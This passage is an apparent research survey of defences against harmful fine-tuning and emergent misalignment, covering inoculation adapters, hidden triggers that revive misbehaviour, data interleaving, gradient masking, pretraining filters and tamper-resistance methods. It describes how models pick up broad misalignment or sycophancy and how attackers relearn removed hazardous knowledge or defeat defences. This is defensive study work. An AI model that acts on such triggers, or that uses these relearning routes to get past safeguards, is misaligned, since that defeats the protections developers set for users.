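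They also tested whether any fixed adapter would work. A random adapter of the same size gave no protection. An adapter trained on an unrelated trait helped in several setups, but much less than one trained on the relevant trait. Zhou and colleagues similarly got only weak protection from a mismatched security vector.

The topic of the adapter's training data mattered less. Adapters trained on the same prompts as the task data worked no better, on average, than those trained on a different dataset. Riché and colleagues used varied data throughout, so their finding doesn't contradict the weaker results from the security vector trained on uniform AdvBench answers.

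### Traits that a prompt can't bring out

Inoculation prompting did badly in the three setups designed to be hard for it. In the hate-speech setup, the model refused to follow the inoculation prompt. The base Gemma model, which had no instruction training, followed its prompt unreliably.

In the third, Llama-3.1-70B learned from 50,000 French answers written in a cipher that shifts the first letter of each word by seven places, the second by eight and so on. "Oui" becomes "vcr". The original model couldn't write in the cipher even when told how the cipher worked, so no prompt could supply the skill in advance. Riché and colleagues instead supplied the skill through an adapter, which they first trained on 48,000 enciphered answers from a different dataset.

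The task adapter then learned to speak French but did not reliably learn the cipher, even though its training data contained no ordinary French. This is the clearest sign that an inoculation adapter can separate two traits that always appear together. With inoculation prompting, the model still learned the cipher.

For the base model, an adapter trained on sycophantic answers would also have learned to follow instructions, which is a useful skill. Riché and colleagues therefore attached a temporary adapter that already followed instructions, so that the inoculation adapter learned mainly the sycophancy. All three versions then partly suppressed sycophancy, while none of the rival methods did.

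All three versions did well across the hard setups, and steering did well in two of them. No pairs of answers passed the usual selection rule for making steering vectors, so Riché and colleagues relaxed it and kept the pairs with the largest difference in score. A weak response to a prompt may therefore be enough for steering even when inoculation prompting fails.

### Hidden triggers

An inoculated model may have learned to misbehave whenever a prompt resembles its training instruction. An inoculation adapter should avoid this, because it is removed after training and is no longer there to act as a trigger. Riché and colleagues also suggest that if the task adapter does learn some of the unwanted trait, that trait may appear only when the inoculation adapter is attached.

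They tested both methods in three setups, using system prompts that did not ask for the unwanted trait. Some prompts negated the training instruction or copied its sentence structure. Others shared a keyword with it or described a job in the same field, such as selling equipment in an adventure-sports shop. In the misalignment setups, they collected 1,920 answers for each prompt.

After inoculation prompting, all four kinds of prompt brought the unwanted trait back. The plain inoculation adapter created no new triggers. GIA had a few weak triggers in one setup, and CGIA had clear triggers in two, though these were much weaker than those from inoculation prompting.

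Some prompts bring out a trait even in the original model. Riché and colleagues suggest correcting for this:

$$\text{trigger strength} = \big[U_{\text{trained}}(P) - U_{\text{trained}}(N)\big] - \big[U_{\text{original}}(P) - U_{\text{original}}(N)\big]$$

$P$ is the prompt under test and $N$ is a neutral prompt. If switching from $N$ to $P$ raises misalignment from 1% to 6% in the trained model and from 0% to 2% in the original model, the trigger strength is 5 − 2 = 3 percentage points.

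Riché and colleagues also had another AI model search for triggers in two of the setups. It held 20 ten-turn conversations with each model, and they then tested every model on the prompts that had produced the worst results in any of them. These prompts did not make the models trained with IA or GIA significantly more misaligned than the original model. This is only weak evidence, as they acknowledge, because a longer search might have found something. The adapters also don't protect against direct requests. A model trained with one was more likely to show the unwanted trait on request than a model trained on clean data.

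### Mixing in ordinary data

A trainer can also add good examples to the data without changing the training program. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues call this method interleaving. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2026), they compared it with KL regularisation, preventative steering, inoculation prompting and LDIFS, which penalises changes in the model's activations. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on 5,400 examples of insecure code or of bad legal, medical or security advice.

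They judged each defence on four criteria: whether it prevented broad misalignment, let the model learn the narrow behaviour in its data, left the model able to learn harmless tasks, and kept its answers coherent. The second criterion makes sense for a provider of hosted fine-tuning that wants customers to get the behaviour they trained for, but it is wrong for the software firm, which doesn't want its model to learn the abuse in its support tickets at all.

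For interleaving, Kaczér and colleagues took answers to harmless questions from WildGuardMix, a public dataset, either at random or according to a score. To calculate the score, they first fine-tuned several models to be misaligned, using domains other than the one they would defend. They then measured how badly these models and the original aligned model predicted each candidate answer:

$$s = \frac{\bar{L}_{\text{misaligned}} - L_{\text{aligned}}}{L_{\text{aligned}} + \varepsilon}$$

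$L$ is the average loss per token. Perplexity is $e^L$, so a gap in one is also a gap in the other. The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps short answers with an unusually low loss from dominating the ranking. Suppose the aligned model has a loss of 1.0 on both a recipe and a kind reply to someone who has quarrelled with a friend. If the misaligned models average 1.05 on the recipe and 1.4 on the kind reply, the scores are about 0.05 and 0.4. The kind reply is more useful because a model that drifts towards misalignment will predict it badly, and the resulting loss pushes the model back towards alignment.

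Many of the top-scoring answers were refusals, which made the trained models less coherent on general questions. Kaczér and colleagues therefore dropped answers with words such as "sorry" near the beginning.

The table averages their results over the four datasets. "Broad" is the share of misaligned answers to general questions, and "narrow" is the share of misaligned answers to new questions from the domain of the training data. Interleaving added 5% more data.

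| Defence | 7B, broad | 7B, narrow | 7B, incoherent | 32B, broad | 32B, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% | 30.3% | 44.4% |
| KL regularisation | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% | 2.8% | 18.7% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% | – | – |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% | 0.6% | 13.1% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% | 4.5% | 31.7% |
| Interleaving, random | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% | 5.2% | 41.2% |
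| Interleaving, selected | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% | 4.5% | 40.7% |

Kaczér and colleagues conclude that interleaving selected data works best overall. This follows from their criteria, since interleaving nearly eliminated broad misalignment in the 7B model and left the narrow behaviour intact. On the same results, steering looks better for the software firm, because it had the lowest rate of broad misalignment in both models and also reduced the narrow kind.

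The evidence for the selection rule itself is weaker. In the 32B model, selected data did little better than random data (4.5% against 5.2%), and both averages come from only one training run per dataset. With 50% extra data the gap was clearer (0.3% against 1.0%), but adding that much data makes training considerably more expensive.

Steering failed badly in reinforcement learning. Kaczér and colleagues trained a 3B model on school mathematics, which normally raised its accuracy from 66% to 91%. When they steered it with an "evil" vector, accuracy stayed at 66% at strength 1 and fell to 38% at strength 5. In reinforcement learning a model learns from its own attempts, and steering may leave it with too few good ones. Inoculation prompting and 5% interleaving both left accuracy at about 91%.

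The inoculation prompt, which described the model as an evil, malicious assistant, worked much better on the 32B model than on the 7B one. Perhaps the larger model adopted this role more readily.

KL regularisation blocked some harmless learning. In one test, the model had to learn arithmetic with altered operators, so that "4 + 2" might equal 8. Accuracy on the three altered versions reached 30–38% with ordinary training, but was 1% or less with KL regularisation. Kaczér and colleagues computed the KL penalty on the training data, so it discouraged the unfamiliar answers that the model had to learn. But on questions in Faroese, accuracy was slightly higher with KL regularisation than with ordinary training.

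This may explain why KL regularisation looks better here than in the comparison by Riché and colleagues. They argue that when the wanted trait is narrow and the unwanted one is broad, any method that limits generalisation will seem to work. In their own setups, the wanted trait has to generalise too.

Neither paper tests the other's preferred method. Kaczér and colleagues also did not search for hidden triggers. This is a concern because Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing in benign data can hide misalignment, and concluded that with the right trigger, a model trained this way is as broadly misaligned as one trained with no defence.

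### Choosing a safeguard

The results suggest asking five questions, in this order:

1. Who runs the training? If strangers will download the model and train it themselves, none of these safeguards will help. A provider of hosted fine-tuning can use any of them, but has to guess what the customer's data will teach.
2. Is the unwanted trait known in advance? If not, the trainer can interleave selected data or, outside reinforcement learning, steer with a general "evil" vector. Both target broad misalignment. Interleaving won't stop the model from learning the specific bad behaviour in the data.
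3. Can a prompt bring the trait out of the original model? If so, inoculation prompting is the cheapest choice, provided the trainer tests for triggers afterwards. If the prompt has only a weak effect, steering may still work.
4. Are there data for an adapter? The examples should be varied and show the trait without the skill that the model has to learn. They can come from an unrelated dataset. A security vector suits a trainer who fine-tunes the backbone, and an inoculation adapter suits one who trains a LoRA adapter. No published test compares the two directly.
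5. How much of the wanted skill can the trainer afford to lose? The plain inoculation adapter is the better choice when the unwanted trait is serious, and GIA when the skill matters more. Because results vary so much between tasks, it is worth trying both.

Suppose the software firm has 20,000 support tickets and trains its own LoRA adapter. It reads 300 tickets at random and finds abuse in nine, or 3%, which suggests about 600 abusive tickets in total. A classifier finds 450 of these, and the firm deletes them. About 150 abusive tickets remain, so the firm still needs a safeguard.

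The firm knows which trait it wants to prevent. It tells the original model to insult customers and sends it 100 test messages. Only four of the replies are abusive, which rules out inoculation prompting. Steering is still possible, but the firm already has examples of abuse, so it decides to make an inoculation adapter.

It shouldn't train the adapter on the 450 deleted tickets as they stand. They also contain technical advice, so the adapter would learn some of the skill that the task adapter is supposed to acquire. Instead, the firm takes several thousand ordinary questions from a public dataset and has another model rewrite the answers in the tone of the abusive tickets. It then trains three task adapters and tests them without the safeguard, with these invented results:

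| Training | Test tickets solved | Abusive replies |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 82% | 6% |
| Plain inoculation adapter | 71% | 0.5% |
| GIA | 79% | 1% |

The firm can accept a loss of four percentage points in tickets solved, so it prefers GIA. It then tests for triggers with a system prompt about handling complaints from angry customers. With this prompt, the share of abusive replies rises from 1% to 4% for the GIA model and from 0% to 1% for the original model. The trigger strength is (4 − 1) − (1 − 0) = 2 percentage points. The firm's complaints team would use a prompt like this every day, so the firm should not deploy this version yet. It could look for more of the 150 remaining tickets and train again, or use the plain adapter if that passes the same test and the firm can accept solving fewer tickets.

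## Confining harmful knowledge to parameters that are then deleted

Security vectors and inoculation adapters hold the harmful behaviour so that the rest of the model doesn't have to learn it. A developer who trains a model from scratch can use the same approach to remove harmful knowledge. The developer confines what the model learns from harmful material to a marked group of parameters, then deletes that group before release. This can also protect open-weight models, because nobody who fine-tunes the model later has to switch anything on.

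### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, every example can change every parameter. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed multiplying the gradient $g$ by a mask $m$ that depends on both the example and the part of the network:

$$\tilde g = m\,g$$

A part of the network learns as usual with a mask of 1 and learns nothing with a mask of 0. A negative mask reverses the gradient's direction, so a gradient of 0.4 multiplied by a mask of −0.75 becomes −0.3. The masks affect only learning, so the whole network still contributes to every prediction during training.

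Their main test used a model with 28 million parameters and 400,000 simple children's stories. The aim was to remove what the model knew about trees, in five steps:

1. Mark every story that contains "tree", "forest" or "woodland", or their plurals. These made up 20% of the data.
2. Add 64 neurons to each of the first five of the model's eight layers.
3. Train the model on all the stories. On words typical of the marked stories, the new neurons learn normally while the original neurons in those five layers get a mask as low as −0.75. "Tree" gets the full mask, "bird" a milder one and "the" none.
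4. Delete the new neurons, then train on 64 ordinary stories to repair the damage, usually for one or two steps.
5. Measure the loss on tree stories and on ordinary stories. Then train on 64 tree stories and measure the loss on other tree stories again.

Cloud and colleagues compared gradient routing with filtering, which trains a new model without the marked stories, and with RMU, a common unlearning method that fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its activations on unwanted text. They also hid some labels, so all three methods treated some of the tree stories as ordinary. Gradient routing removed more than filtering when labels were incomplete, both before and after relearning, but filtering resisted relearning best when labels were complete. With complete labels, gradient routing did only about as well as RMU once the researchers allowed for the general damage gradient routing caused,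 and relearning undid most of RMU's effect.

The general damage grew with the amount of data routed and is easy to see in the model's writing. In a story about a kind girl called Lily, one model wrote "a sad boy sitting bald man sitting heart empty". A filtered model stayed fluent, but when given an opening sentence about a big oak tree, it treated the tree as a shiny character named Bob who goes to a shop for thread.

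Cloud and colleagues then tried this on a model with 700 million parameters. They routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. They trained the model on educational web pages and biology papers from WMDP, a benchmark that uses fairly harmless material as a stand-in for knowledge about weapons. After deleting those neurons, they repaired the model by training it on web text, then trained it on two of the biology papers for 20 steps.

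| Text | Loss before deletion | After deletion | After repair and relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology papers | 2.60 | 4.28 | 2.78 |
| Web pages | 2.93 | 4.86 | 2.96 |

The lasting effect is modest, although Cloud and colleagues call these results striking. After relearning from only two papers, the model's loss was 0.18 higher, which means it gave the correct next token about 17% less probability on average.

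### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, revised the method in work for Anthropic and its fellowship programme. They marked a small part of every layer, consisting of 64 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier words. Training then treats three groups of text differently:

| Text | Making predictions | Learning |
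|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | whole network active | only the marked part learns |
| Labelled as safe | marked part switched off | only the rest learns |
| Unlabelled | whole network active | everything learns |

Training on safe text with the marked part switched off teaches the rest of the network to work without it, which should limit the damage from deleting it.

The new version also applies the mask later. Training computes gradients backwards from the output, layer by layer. Cloud and colleagues blocked the gradient as it passed through certain neurons, which also changed what earlier layers learned. Shilov and colleagues compute every gradient normally, then set those of the unmarked parameters to zero just before the update. This also stops unwanted text from updating some weights in the masked layers and all the weights in the other layers, as it could in the older version.

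They tested it by removing biology from a model with 254 million parameters, trained on the English Wikipedia. A classifier sorted whole articles by topic and labelled 3.7% of the text as biology, so facts about biology in articles on medicine or chemistry were not labelled as biology. A weak filter removed only the biology articles, while a strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science.

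To make the losses easier to interpret, Shilov and colleagues worked out how much compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. They also fine-tuned each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything.

| Method | Related subjects, equivalent computing | General knowledge, equivalent computing | Biology text needed to relearn |
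|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 38% less | 5–6% less | 92 million tokens |
| Weak filter | 7% less | 10% more | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 67% less | 15% more | 92 million |
| RMU | – | – | 13 million |

The filtered models gained general knowledge because they trained for the same number of steps on the remaining data, and so processed more of it. Masking reduced general ability somewhat but preserved much more knowledge of medicine and chemistry than the strict filter did. In biology, the masked model did as well as an ordinary model trained with 99% less computing, and the filtered models did as well as one trained with about 95% less.

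The masked model needed seven times as much text to relearn biology as a model treated with RMU. That amount equals two-thirds of all the text labelled as biology in the dataset, which was only about 137 million tokens. The masked model was also slightly worse at everything, which could explain some of this resistance. Shilov and colleagues therefore repeated the test against filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at a similar level of general knowledge. The masked model then took about as long to relearn as the weakly filtered one, but its biology loss fell faster at first, so the deletion had probably removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

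One training run could in principle supply two models, a complete one for vetted researchers and a reduced one for everyone else. With the settings above, however, even the complete model was only as good at biology as a model trained with 85% less compute. With a looser mask, this figure was 30% before deletion and 88% after.

These models are tiny by current standards, and a higher loss on Wikipedia articles doesn't prove that a model has lost a dangerous ability. Shilov and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept.

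### What happens to mislabelled data

Masking looks more complicated than filtering out text labelled harmful, and the case for it rests on the harmful text that the labels miss. A filter leaves that text in the training data, and the whole model learns from it. With masking, much of what the model learns from that text can end up in the marked part even though the text is unlabelled, an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption.

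The explanation resembles the one for security vectors. Labelled examples first teach the marked part to predict harmful text. The marked part is also active on unlabelled text, so the loss is already low on a harmful example that was not labelled, and the rest of the network learns little from it.

A model with two adjustable numbers gives a rough idea of the effect. Let $a$ be what the marked part contributes to predicting harmful text and $b$ what the rest contributes. Both start at 0, and the loss is

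$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a-b)^2$$

Every harmful example raises $a$, but only the unlabelled ones raise $b$. If a share $u$ of the examples is unlabelled, $b$ grows $u$ times as fast as $a$, and learning stops when they add up to 1. At that point

$$b = \frac{u}{1+u}$$

If the labels miss 20% of the harmful text, $b$ ends at 0.17 and stays there after deletion. If a filter misses the same 20%, the model has no marked part to take up some of the learning, so $b$ eventually reaches 1, though this takes five times as long as with no filter.

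Shilov and colleagues measured the effect in a model with 64 million parameters, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the knowledge to remove. They left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it, which is 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This percentage, the leakage, stayed between 0.5% and 2% when they left up to 40% unlabelled. It also fell steadily as the model grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. The fall with size is encouraging, but large commercial models are thousands of times bigger.

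Absorption also extends to related words. When Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single number in a model's activations, words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that number.

Confinement fails for harmful text that was not labelled if the parameters marked for deletion are inactive when the model reads it. Cloud and colleagues tested an older design, DEMix, that sends labelled and unlabelled text through separate blocks of neurons. Unless every story about trees was labelled, deleting the block for labelled text did not remove the model's knowledge of trees, because the other block had learned about them from the unlabelled stories.

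Selective gradient masking has the same weakness when someone labels harmful text as safe, because the marked part is switched off for text with that label. In the Spanish experiment, all the missed text went into the unlabelled group, so the low leakage figures don't cover this mistake. A developer should probably label text as safe only when very sure that it is, and leave doubtful cases unlabelled.

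Absorption should also be weak for harmful text that has little in common with the labelled examples. If all the labelled examples are about viruses, the marked part will do little to predict an unlabelled document about chemical weapons, so the rest of the network will learn from that document.

### Filtering the pretraining data

One advantage of filtering is that researchers have tested it on much larger models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Their strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase. In a weaker version, a small classifier rechecked documents flagged in the final phase and restored some of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used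 for training.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge with WMDP's multiple-choice questions. Because always choosing the longest of the four answers gets 46% of these questions right, the researchers removed those that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also tested the models without showing them the choices.

The filtered models knew much less about biological threats, and their scores in unrelated subjects didn't fall noticeably. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biology papers, more than ten times as much as earlier defences applied after pretraining had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't change their knowledge of threats, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, which fine-tunes a finished model to disrupt its activations on harmful text.

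The 300 million tokens can't be compared directly with the 85–92 million that restored biology knowledge in the models trained on filtered Wikipedia. O'Brien and colleagues used models 27 times larger and scored answers to questions, whereas Shilov and colleagues measured the loss on biology articles.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 training steps is not much of an obstacle in itself, since anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They think good training data may be harder to get. The WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might be even harder to assemble.

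The main weakness of filtering is that a model can use knowledge it never learned if someone puts it in the prompt, although someone who already has the right passage needs the model less. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied abstract. Shilov and colleagues expect selective gradient masking to have the same weakness.

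Filters also remove useful text. Shilov and colleagues note that a classifier from *Deep Ignorance* detects 98% of hazardous biology text, but only 44% of the text it flags is hazardous.

Removing knowledge probably does little to prevent general behaviour such as abuse. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies that need no special knowledge. For example, a model that has read ordinary bank letters can write a fraudulent email to a neighbour without having seen one like it.

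### Distilling an unlearned model

Filtering and masking both require a developer to train the model from scratch with labelled data. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from a model that already has the unwanted knowledge. Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher.

Lee and colleagues first tested whether a model trained to behave as if it had never learned something would also be slow to relearn it. They took a 100-million-parameter model that had learned English and Korean, and trained it to copy an English-only model's outputs on text in both languages until the two nearly matched. When they then fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A new model with random starting weights, trained on the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly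 as the English-only model.

The bilingual model had therefore kept some knowledge of Korean that didn't show in its outputs, and distilling the model into fresh weights left that knowledge behind. Lee and colleagues also used standard unlearning to suppress Korean, or multiplication and division, and then distilled the imperfectly unlearned model into a fresh student. The student resisted relearning much better than its teacher, in some cases almost as well as a filtered model. It also inherited the teacher's faults. In the arithmetic test, RMU left its teacher with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, compared with 80% for a better method, and its student was less resistant to relearning.

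Training a new student costs a great deal, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

$N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its size and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model is erased. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 0.50 with a noise value of 0.20 becomes 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.212. A larger $\alpha$ slows relearning but makes the repair take longer. At its strongest, this method, called UNDO, matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the computing and needing labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

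The results were weaker on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. UNDO slowed the return of WMDP knowledge, but the model's average score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 4.88%. Other methods struck a similar balance between resisting relearning and preserving general knowledge. Lee and colleagues suspect that they distilled too little to repair the model, since they used an amount of text equal to 0.015% of the original training data. A distilled model could presumably also use dangerous knowledge supplied in the prompt, since the student learns to read and reason from its teacher.

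### What a deletion test can establish

If a model gets worse at biology when a developer deletes some neurons, the model was using those neurons, but the damage may have little to do with biology. In the test with 700 million parameters, deletion raised the loss on web pages more than on biology papers, and only after repair was the damage greater on biology papers.

To test whether training with routing had put the knowledge about trees in the added neurons, Cloud and colleagues added the same neurons to a control model, trained it without routing and then deleted them. The deletion had almost no effect, so routing was responsible for the first model's loss of that knowledge.

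A high loss can also overstate how much a model has forgotten. Deletion might make every biology term very improbable but leave intact most of the model's knowledge of how those terms relate. Shilov and colleagues therefore adjusted the overall probability of each token in the vocabulary before measuring the loss. They also checked that the loss had risen across many biology tokens, rather than enormously on a few.

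None of this shows that the remaining parameters lack the knowledge. They may hold a second copy that the model rarely used while the marked part was there. The bilingual model gives reason for doubt, because it relearned Korean quickly even though its outputs had matched those of a model that had never seen the language.

Only a relearning test can detect such leftover knowledge, and it needs a comparison with a model of similar general ability that never saw the material. In the Wikipedia experiment, the model treated with RMU relearned biology in 50 steps, while the strictly filtered model took 350, so RMU had left much of the knowledge in place. The model with deleted parameters also took 350 steps, which is good evidence that little biology remained, at least for that kind of fine-tuning. The virology test had no filtered model for comparison, so it can't show whether the remaining parameters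 still held some of the knowledge.

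## Training released weights to resist harmful fine-tuning

Filtering and selective gradient masking have to start before pretraining. Unlearning methods such as RMU work on a finished model, but a little fine-tuning usually undoes them. In immunisation, the developer trains the finished model once more before release, in most cases on examples of the harm in question, to try to make such fine-tuning work poorly.

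### Why relearning is fast

Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, reverses ordinary training. The developer makes harmful answers less probable by minimising the negative of their usual loss:

$$L_{\text{ascent}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim D_{harm}} \; L\big(f(X;\theta),\, Y\big)$$

The loss on an answer has no upper limit, so this training can keep pushing until it has damaged the whole model. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) has a brake. It compares the model's probability for a harmful answer, $\pi_\theta$, with that of a copy saved before unlearning, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

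$$L_{\text{NPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(Y \mid X)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(Y \mid X)}\right)$$

The push weakens as the answer becomes less probable. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) sets $\beta$ to 0.0225. At that setting, the push on a 200-token answer falls to 19% of its original strength once each token has become about 40% less probable.

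Both methods, like RMU, make harmful answers improbable, but this does little to slow relearning, because an improbable answer has a high loss and so a large gradient. In the earlier one-logit example, a model that complies 1% of the time needs 5.6 steps of harmful training to reach 50%. If unlearning first cuts its compliance a hundredfold, to 0.01%, the logit falls from −4.6 to −9.2 and the training takes 10.2 steps, less than twice as long.

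Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, make a more general argument. If $C$ is the largest curvature of the loss and $\theta^*$ a set of weights that does the harmful task well, then plain gradient descent is guaranteed to bring the gradient down to a size $\epsilon$ within

$$k = \frac{C^2\,\|\theta_0 - \theta^*\|^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

steps. A developer who wants $k$ to be large can try to move the released weights $\theta_0$ further from $\theta^*$. But the weights of a pretrained model already lie close to good weights for most tasks, and gradient ascent has not moved them far enough away to matter.

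Their measurements fit this account. At a learning rate of 0.00001, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on WMDP's questions about biological threats rose from 48% to over 60% in 20 steps. After RMU lowered its accuracy to 26%, the model needed only 30 steps to pass 60%. After NPO, it started at 28% and needed 40 steps.

### Protecting refusals and erasing harmful representations

Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, found that harmful fine-tuning shifts the activations on which a model's refusals depend. They call this harmful embedding drift. Vaccine trains the model to refuse even when something disturbs those activations:

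$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim D_{refuse}} \Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho} L\big(f(X;\theta,\delta),\, Y\big)\Big]$$

The inner step searches for the perturbation $\delta$, of size at most $\rho$, that most weakens the refusal. The outer step trains the model to refuse despite it. In the objective behind security vectors, the inner step instead minimises the loss.

Vaccine needs only harmful requests paired with refusals, so the developer doesn't have to collect dangerous answers. Each training step requires an extra gradient calculation to find the disturbance $\delta$. Huang, Hu and Liu, who designed Vaccine for hosted fine-tuning, report that it makes refusals more robust on Llama 2, OPT and Vicuna and preserves reasoning on harmless prompts. Its weakness is that the objective covers only disturbances up to a fixed size, and a long enough run of harmful training can presumably cause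 a larger one.

Representation noising, or RepNoise, aims at the harmful knowledge itself. In the 2024 paper that also tested security vectors, Rosati and colleagues proposed removing the information that a later attacker's training would build on. Li and colleagues describe its three aims, which one can write as

$$L = L_{\text{benign}} \;-\; \beta L_{\text{harm}} \;+\; \alpha\, D\big(h(X_{harm}),\, N\big)$$

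The first term preserves ordinary ability, and the second is gradient ascent on harmful answers. In the third, $h$ is the model's activations on harmful text, $N$ is random noise, and $D$ is the distance between their distributions. If a request for a fraudulent bank email and a request for stolen card numbers both produce noise, later layers lack the information to determine which answer to give.

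RepNoise applies the ascent at every layer, and Rosati and colleagues found that it removed harmful information less effectively without this part. The number of harmful examples also strongly affected the quality of the defence. However, running the defence for more passes through the data produced a model that was easy to attack. A developer therefore can't strengthen RepNoise just by running it for longer, and may need to collect more harmful examples instead.

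Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, offer an explanation for RepNoise's failures. Their plots of gradients from a model trained with RepNoise show that the gradients of harmful examples pointed in scattered directions, but were not far enough from those of benign examples. An attacker with more data can average out this scatter. If the gradients differ only by independent noise, averaging over 100 examples makes the noise ten times smaller and leaves the direction the attacker needs intact.

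### Training against simulated attacks

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues introduced self-destructing models in 2023. They looked for weights that someone could still fine-tune for harmless tasks but that form a local optimum for harmful ones. At a local optimum, every small change to the weights makes the model worse at the harmful task, so gradient descent can't improve its performance on that task.

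Rosati and colleagues doubt that a developer can rely on trapping harmful fine-tuning in a poor local optimum in a large network. Research on deep networks suggests that such optima are rare, finding one may take an impractical amount of computing, and training with some added noise can escape it. Wang and colleagues object that the original method did not tie the harmful task to the benign ones, so the models remained vulnerable to high learning rates and large harmful datasets.

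Tamper-resistant safeguards, or TAR, adapt the idea to language models. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, used them both to restrict knowledge about weapons and to protect refusals. The training has an inner and an outer loop:

1. The inner loop takes the current weights and fine-tunes a copy on harmful data, as an attacker would.
2. The developer measures how unsafe the attacked copy has become.
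3. The outer loop changes the original weights so that the same attack would leave a safer model.
4. A second loss keeps the original model useful on ordinary text.

If $\text{att}(\theta)$ stands for the weights after a simulated attack, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{att}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{att}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

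$L_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the attacked model is still safe. The two coefficients set the balance between resistance and ordinary ability.

TAR requires the developer to have harmful data for the inner loop and to do many small fine-tuning runs. It also prepares the model only for attacks that resemble the simulated ones. Tamirisa and colleagues concluded that TAR was the first method to withstand the rigorous attacks they considered, but other researchers later tested it and found much weaker protection.

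### Making harmful training ruin the model

SEAM, the method that Wang, Zhu and Wang propose, allows the attacker's training to succeed but makes it destroy the model's general ability. Let $g_{harm}$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and $g_{benign}$ the gradient on ordinary ones. SEAM adds their cosine similarity to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{unlearn}} + \alpha L_{\text{refuse}} + \beta\,\frac{g_{harm}\cdot g_{benign}}{\|g_{harm}\|\,\|g_{benign}\|}$$

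The last term is lowest when the two gradients point in opposite directions. In that case, a step that lowers the harmful loss raises the benign loss.

A model with two parameters, $x$ and $y$, shows the effect. Both are 0 at release, and the two losses are

$$L_{harm} = \tfrac12\big[(x-2)^2 + (y-1)^2\big], \qquad L_{benign} = \tfrac12\big[(x+1)^2 + (y+1)^2\big]$$

The harmful gradient at release is (−2, −1) and the benign gradient is (1, 1). Their cosine similarity is −0.95, so they point in nearly opposite directions. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step of harmful training moves the parameters to (0.2, 0.1).

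| | Harmful loss | Benign loss |
|---|---|---|
| At release | 2.500 | 1.000 |
| After one step of harmful training | 2.025 | 1.325 |
| After ten steps of harmful training | 0.304 | 4.015 |
| After one step of benign training instead | 2.810 | 0.810 |

The single harmful step lowers the harmful loss by 0.475 and raises the benign loss by 0.325. After ten harmful steps, the model fits the harmful examples well, but its loss on everything else is four times the original. An honest user who trains on benign data improves the model on that data and also moves it away from harm.

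The gradients stay opposed in this example because the best weights for the two tasks lie in opposite directions. SEAM makes the gradients oppose each other only around the released weights, without guaranteeing that they stay opposed as an attacker's fine-tuning moves the weights away. The unlearning term helps by raising the harmful loss at the start, so the attacker has to take more steps, and each step adds to the damage. The refusal term trains the model to decline the same harmful prompts. When Wang and colleagues left this term out in an ablation study, the model lost most of its general ability before any attack.

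Calculating how the cosine changes with the weights would normally require a table of second derivatives with one row and one column per parameter. For seven billion parameters, that is 49 billion billion entries. Wang and colleagues instead move the weights slightly in a direction $v$ and compare the gradients before and after:

$$Hv \approx \frac{g(\theta + \epsilon v) - g(\theta)}{\epsilon}$$

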